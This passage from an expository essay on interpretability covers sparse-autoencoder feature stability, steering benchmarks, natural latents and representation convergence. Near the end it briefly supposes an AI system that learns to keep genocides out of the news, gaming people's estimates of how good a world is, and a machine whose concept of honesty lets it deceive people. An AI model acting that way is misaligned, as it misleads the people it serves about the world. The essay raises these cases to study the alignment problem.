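TopK has the fewest stable features here, although it recovered the most true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. One explanation is that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, don't consist of independent directions. If so, success on artificial data is a poor guide to which design to trust.

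Gerasimov and colleagues removed a random set of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the rebuilt activations and the model's next-token predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. Unstable features were therefore more often about fragments of spelling than about meaning.

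Although the individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is the rotation problem from the Big Five on a small scale. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable feature.

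They also repeated Heap and colleagues' comparison. On a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although labels could still score highly. Checking stability therefore revealed a difference that label scores could miss. A stable feature still isn't guaranteed to be real, because two runs of the same procedure may share a bias, just as two personality questionnaires may share assumptions.

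### More data and larger dictionaries

More training data makes features more reproducible, but not fully reproducible. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the proportion of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Those trained on 5 million rebuilt activations nearly as well as the reference. But on Gemma-2-2B, the share of a BatchTopK autoencoder's features that closely matched features in the reference was only 2% with 5 million activations and 29% with 50 million.

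Labels did not consistently improve with more data, and in several settings they got worse. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were as different from each other as possible, the labels scored higher than with random selection in 79% of comparisons, but the autoencoders usually rebuilt the activations less accurately. Choosing an autoencoder by its label scores could therefore give a less faithful description of the network.

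Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on part of the data and on all of it eventually agree, but they assume that the best solution is unique apart from the order of the features, which more data can't guarantee. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their runs to the many separate solutions that training can end in.

The size of the dictionary also affects which features are found. Leask and colleagues describe a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters in a larger dictionary. Neither version is wrong, since they differ only in level of detail, but the researcher chooses the number of features, just as with the number of topics in a topic model.

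Features can merge as well as split. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and a picture of a blue square would activate two of them. A dictionary with nine features could have one for every combination, such as "blue square", so each picture would activate only one. The pressure for sparsity favours the larger dictionary, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

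To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved features from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 into smaller ones. Some features only duplicated information that the smaller dictionaries already had, but others made the rebuilt activations more accurate, so the smaller dictionaries had been missing some information.

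Leask and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders do not find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task, which seems sensible. The Einstein feature can still be meaningful even if it can be divided, just as people understand the word "Einstein" even though they can describe him as a famous scientist from Germany. But the result counts against treating a dictionary as an inventory of everything a model represents. For example, if one dictionary has no feature for deception, a researcher can't conclude that the model has no concept of it.

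### Raising and lowering a feature

Researchers can intervene on a language model far more easily than on a person's intelligence or personality. They can change how strongly a feature is active, which is called steering. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

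Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain a common procedure. First record the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, e = x − x̂. Then set the chosen feature f to a new value α, rebuild the activation, and add e back. Because the decoder only adds up directions, all the other features cancel, leaving

x_new = x + (α − z_f) d_f

Steering pushes the activation along a single direction. This tests how that direction affects the model's output, but provides little evidence about whether the encoder detects the right concept in text. A label based on when a feature is active may not describe how the feature affects the output when someone increases it.

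*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways of making a model write about a given concept. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero in any of the three ratings scores 0. A method therefore can't score well by forcing a concept into every sentence until the text becomes nonsense. Wu and colleagues found that even simple methods steered better than sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than either an autoencoder or LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

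Jørgensen and Hansen replied that this was partly due to the labels. Instead of asking a language model for labels, they used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked how well the proportion of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted whether the post had the tag. They kept the best matches among features that also appeared to affect the model's output. On Gemma 2, steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, but still not as well as prompting.

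This is a real improvement, but its cause is uncertain because Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the strength α separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features. Their procedure selects concepts for which the dictionary has a suitable feature, while a user usually starts with a concept that may lack one. The procedure also needs labelled text, which removes some of the advantage of discovering features without supervision.

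Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison with prompting unfair in one respect, because developers train language models to follow instructions. The comparison also matters less for whether features have meaning. If raising a feature labelled "baseball" reliably makes a model write about baseball, that supports the label in a way no correlation could, even if typing "write about baseball" works better.

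Successful interventions can still be weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether interventions could change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. Autoencoders with partly random weights scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A large enough set of directions apparently includes some that change the right fact, whether or not training found the network's own features.

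### What causal evidence would establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often draw causal conclusions from evidence that can't support them, and that this is why many findings fail in new situations. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question. Applied to a model's refusal to answer harmful requests, the questions are:

1. **Association.** Does a feature predict whether the model refuses?
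2. **Intervention.** Does changing the feature alter how often the model refuses, over some set of prompts?
3. **Counterfactual.** When the model answered a particular harmful prompt, would a certain change to the feature have made it refuse?

Label scores are correlational evidence, so they don't show whether a feature affects the model's output. For example, a feature might be active whenever a request mentions weapons, and the model might usually refuse such requests. The feature would then predict refusals. But if a separate computation, also triggered by the words about weapons, produces the refusals, lowering the feature's activation would not change them.

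Steering answers the second kind of question. Joshi and colleagues say that it establishes a "control handle" on the model's behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that the model itself uses the feature to represent the concept. A direction that increases refusals might combine several concepts, such as caution and politeness, and other directions might increase refusals as much. The direction might also work only on prompts like those tested. To support the stronger claim, a researcher could check that the direction works on new kinds of text and doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

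Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them, and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. But they classified claims largely by their verbs, and a researcher who writes that a feature "encodes" a concept may mean only that it predicts the concept. The count is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of false findings, and Joshi and colleagues say much the same.

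Some researchers think interpretability doesn't need a theory of this kind. Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers should judge methods by how well they perform on practical test tasks related to the researchers' ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if whatever produced it will still be present outside the task. They cite classifiers, built on features from sparse autoencoders, that failed when the kind of text changed. Steinhardt's shopkeeper had the same problem, since his estimate of demand for cold drinks was accurate until the weather changed.

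The reply explains convincingly what can go wrong, but it doesn't remove the need for the pragmatic approach. Joshi and colleagues admit that guarantees about counterfactuals are exceptionally hard to obtain. Theorems that guarantee the recovery of true concepts also rely on assumptions about the data, which researchers may be able to check only by trying the features on new tasks.

One of Joshi and colleagues' own proposals makes such an assumption fairly concrete. Their method learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts, and can recover the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. To obtain a feature for sentiment, a researcher might collect favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same hotels. But if all the favourable reviews are of hotels and all the unfavourable ones are of restaurants, sentiment and topic change together, and the method can't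 separate them. The researcher can check the texts for this problem before training, and fix it by collecting unfavourable hotel reviews.

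## When two models must share a variable

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. Two models can also make the same predictions about everything observable and still have unrelated latent variables, such as a disease in one and a copy of fever in the other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which this can't happen. When they hold, a person can be sure that a variable in their model can be translated into someone else's, even if they haven't seen the other model.

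### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob have each built a model of the same part of the world, and any given observation has the same probability under both models. They also agree on how to divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, which might come from different places or different times. Alice's latent variable, A, may be quite different from Bob's, B, but each must account for the whole connection between the parts. This is the assumption of conditional independence, which means that once A is known, or once B is, X₁ doesn't help to predict X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call it mediation, because any information that the two parts share has to go through the variable.

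Their other condition is redundancy. A variable is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, someone could tell a bicycle's colour from any one of several small patches of a photograph of it. A patch may leave some doubt, which Wentworth and Lorell measure by H(A | X₁), the uncertainty in bits that remains about the colour A after seeing the patch X₁.

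A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Mediation ensures that it contains everything the two parts share, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing found in only one of them.

### Why Bob's variable must contain Alice's

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. Suppose that B mediates and A is redundant, and fix a value of B. The two parts are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both are equal to A. Let q be the probability that A takes some particular value, given this value of B. The probability that both calculations produce that value is q², because they are independent, and it is also q, because they always agree. So

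q² = q

and q must be 0 or 1. Once B is known, only one value of A is possible.

If Alice's variable A is natural, it is therefore a function of Bob's variable B. If B is also natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how their values are labelled. The result also holds approximately. If each part leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about A, and B mediates exactly, then B leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about A.

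Alice can't get this guarantee from any weaker condition. Bob might let B be a copy of X₁, which mediates trivially because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. For A to be a function of that B, it must be a function of X₁. Bob might instead have copied X₂, so A must also be a function of X₂, which makes A redundant.

The hidden class that copied fever was a choice of this kind. The doctor can't translate her disease into that model, because fever alone leaves 0.47 bits of doubt about whether a patient has it. More symptoms reduce the doubt. If she records ten, each with probability 0.9 in one class and 0.1 in the other, a group of five leaves only about 0.04 bits. Any model that accounts for the connection between two such groups must then leave at most about 0.09 bits of doubt about the disease.

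### A coin and a gas

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is heads if most of the flips were heads. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two medians nearly always agree, so the median is approximately redundant. They are likely to differ only if the coin is almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so these almost fair coins have a bias between 0.47 and 0.53. They make up 6% of the possibilities, and for them the median contributes up to one bit, so the average is roughly 0.06 bits. The exact figure is 0.058.

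The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. By the theorem, it determines the first median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise. Someone who knows the bias would learn nothing more about the first batch from the second, so knowing the bias must be at least as useful for predicting the first median as having seen the second batch.

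The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. If the first batch had 900 heads, Carol should expect about 900 in the second, but the median only lets her expect more than 500. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them. The bias accounts for much more, but 1,000 flips aren't enough to determine it to many decimal places. If Carol rounds it finely, she will often get different values from the two batches, and if she rounds it coarsely, it no longer accounts for everything they share.

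How she divides the flips also matters. One flip gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant if she treats every flip as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell's bound on the error also gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend grouping observations into a few large chunks.

Their standard example from physics is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Any small region with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and these estimates nearly agree, so temperature is approximately redundant. It also approximately mediates between regions that are not too close together, because once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of molecules in one region gives almost no further information about another.

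Wentworth explains why in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Each collision between molecules in a gas magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the only initial knowledge that still helps an observer make predictions is of quantities that don't change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. This would be true for a human, an alien or a machine, because it follows from how gases behave and not from how the observer thinks. Few of the variables in earlier sections have an argument of this kind to support them.

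### What the guarantee leaves out

Exact natural latents are rare. Redundancy requires a function of X₁ that always equals a function of X₂. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ can occur, however rarely, both functions must be constant. Fever and rash occur in all four combinations, so they have no exact natural latent. Most interesting cases are approximate, and some sets of observations have no useful natural latent.

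The requirement that both models divide the data into the same parts also matters. Suppose the doctor divides her ten symptoms into two groups of five, but Bob puts fever in one part and the remaining nine symptoms in the other. A latent variable that copies fever then satisfies the mediation condition for Bob's parts, but still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the disease.

Rough agreement on predictions also doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob share a latent variable. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but gives a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰ to the two being unrelated. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. For Alice, the whole message is very nearly a natural latent. For Bob, a variable with no content is enough, because there is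 almost no connection to explain. Their latent variables differ by a million bits, although by a standard measure their predictions are only about 50 bits apart.

Some readers thought concepts should behave this way. One wrote that a short scientific paper can overturn a researcher's whole picture of the brain, so a small amount of evidence may rightly change concepts a lot. Another doubted that two people with broadly similar experience would ever differ as Alice and Bob do here. These are reasonable replies to the example, but the readers also concede that 50 bits is a large disagreement, and they don't offer a better measure of how close two models must be.

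Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, which is to construct a latent variable by redrawing each part at random, given all the others. The two versions of this variable still differ by about a million bits in what they reveal about the message, but what a given value implies about the message differs by only about 100 bits on average. They later proved a general bound for this construction, but they call the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of parts.

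The theorem also proves only that a translation exists. If Bob encrypts the temperature, Alice's variable is still a function of his, but she may have no practical way to calculate hers from his. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate must still find out which words refer to which natural latents.

Even a perfect translation between two models may yield a variable that no one understands. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to this work, calls a latent variable "intuitive" if people find it easy to think with, as toddlers do with balls and dogs, and predicts that every natural latent will be intuitive. The million-bit channel is a counterexample. If the output always copies the input, the message is an exact natural latent, but its million random digits mean nothing to anyone. Similarly, the batch in which cells were processed may be a natural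 latent even if no biologist has thought of it.

A natural latent need not be a single cause. With a long enough battery of tests, both Spearman's g and Thomson's total of small abilities might qualify.

### From gases to friendship

Wentworth and Lorell hope that their conditions will help explain why people understand each other. Children learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things it could mean. The broader conjecture, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same high-level concepts, according to the topic page *natural abstraction*.

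The theorem gives this some support. A system with limited capacity has a reason to keep only what one part of the world reveals about another, and a natural latent is the smallest variable that captures this information. But the theorem doesn't show that most human concepts are natural latents, and critics think the examples are too few and too easy. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by an otherwise sympathetic researcher, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs, trees and biased coins and rarely discussing anything like friendship or loyalty. It proposes working carefully through a fixed list of concepts, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

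Readers suggested harder cases. Stools, office chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically except that one person can sit on them, so the concept of a chair may depend on having a body that sits. Another reader raised honesty. A person who puts out poisoned bait deceives the ants, but few people would call that dishonest, perhaps because nobody thinks of ants as partners in a conversation. A machine that regarded people the same way might have a concept of honesty that allowed it to deceive them.

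A critic of *The Plan − 2025 Update* similarly objected that love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. The critic also thought the theory lumped together things that should be kept apart, such as a particular tree and the category of trees. The theorem still applies to any variables that meet its conditions, but these objections cast doubt on how much of human thought it covers, which only worked examples can settle.

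### Evidence from neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell cite neural networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. Two networks' lists may differ in length and their entries may not correspond, so researchers compare how each network relates inputs to one another. For instance, they can check whether photographs that get similar lists from one network have captions that get similar lists from the other.

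In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two flaws in these comparisons. The first is that some popular measures, which compare the two sets of representations as a whole, give positive scores even to unrelated networks. For example, if two networks produced only independent random numbers for 1,000 inputs, linear centred kernel alignment would give a score of about 0.09 with 100 numbers per input and about 0.5 with 1,000. Larger networks can therefore seem more alike merely because their lists are longer.

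The second flaw comes from comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, pairing each photograph with the wrong caption, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They counted a score as similarity only if it exceeded nearly all the scores from shuffled inputs. Most of the convergence on global measures then disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still agreed to a significant degree about which inputs were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. A measure of shared neighbours is also less prone to the first flaw. With 1,001 inputs and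 ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would share only 1% of their neighbours by chance, however long their lists were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. It reports that the relations between inputs also converge across the whole representation, and finds the same pattern in networks for video and text. But the convergence weakened at both scales as the researchers required distances to match more closely. Both papers therefore suggest that networks match better in which things they represent as alike than in exactly how alike they represent them.

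Researchers disagree about the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations, and that even real agreement wouldn't determine what a representation is about or show that the networks had found a single underlying reality.

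None of these measures tests for natural latents. Two networks could both represent photographs of dogs as similar even if neither has a variable that mediates between parts of a photograph and can be read from each part. Their representations may also match because people chose and described the training data. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that latent variables belong to the environment someone observed, and that language models are trained mostly on human writing. Wentworth himself describes it as a wide-open question how structure in the world comes to be represented inside a network.

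### Caring about things in one's own model

Translation matters most when someone acts on another person's behalf. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth starts from the fact that people care about things they infer, such as other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the things themselves, not just their own beliefs about them. A woman whose brother disappeared ten years ago may want him to be alive and happy, even if she will never find out.

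Suppose an AI assistant shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world as high as a peaceful one. When they see mass graves on the news, they rank the world lower. The assistant may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It has learned what affects people's estimate of how good a world is, but they wanted it to improve the world itself.

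The assistant could be told to pursue what people really value instead of what they believe they are getting, but the variable they value may not correspond to anything in the world. Some people value the happiness of ghosts, for example, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what giving those people what they want would involve. Steinhardt worried that an analyst's model of people might be wrong. Wentworth adds that people's own models of the world are wrong too, and that no analyst can choose better ones for them. An assistant that adopts a person's model will inherit its mistakes, but if it uses a more accurate model, the variables that the person cares about may not appear in it.

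The pointers problem is Wentworth's name for the task of finding what, if anything, such variables correspond to. Observing people's behaviour is of limited help. A man may care about the happiness of strangers his choices will never affect, so we can't infer from his choices how much he cares.

A review published with the essay calls the problem important but not very new, because de Blanc had already described something similar, an "ontological crisis" in which an agent replaces its model of the world and must reinterpret its goals. The reviewer thinks Wentworth neglects the fact that people learn. In the reviewer's proposal, a person starts with a rough model that leaves many details open, and the person's values are defined on the states of that model. Every more detailed theory must come with a map ι from its own states to the rough ones. If r is the value of a rough state, the value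 of a detailed state s is

r(ι(s))

A woman who wants a warm bath can learn that heat is the motion of molecules without having to decide again what she wants. The map classifies each arrangement of molecules as "warm" or "cold", and she values it accordingly. The assistant would use her assumptions as well as her values, but would do better than she could because it has more information and computing power.

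This works well when people discover what something is made of. It also works for ghosts if the rough model allows for a world without any, since the person's values would then cover that world. A believer who had never considered such a world might have no values for it, and the map would then give the assistant no guidance. The reviewer also leaves open what to do when two theories predict the same observations but assign them different values.

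Natural latents provide another partial answer. If what a person values is a natural latent over some parts of the world, then any better theory that makes the same predictions about those parts, and accounts for the connection between them, must contain it. Trees probably qualify, since even an alien could learn something about other trees by examining one. A genocide may qualify too, because it leaves traces in graves, empty villages and survivors' memories, so an assistant could learn of it in several ways even if no picture showed it. Private happiness is a harder case because, as Wentworth notes, a smiling face may conceal misery. If nothing else reveals the misery, it isn't redundant, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone else's model contains it.
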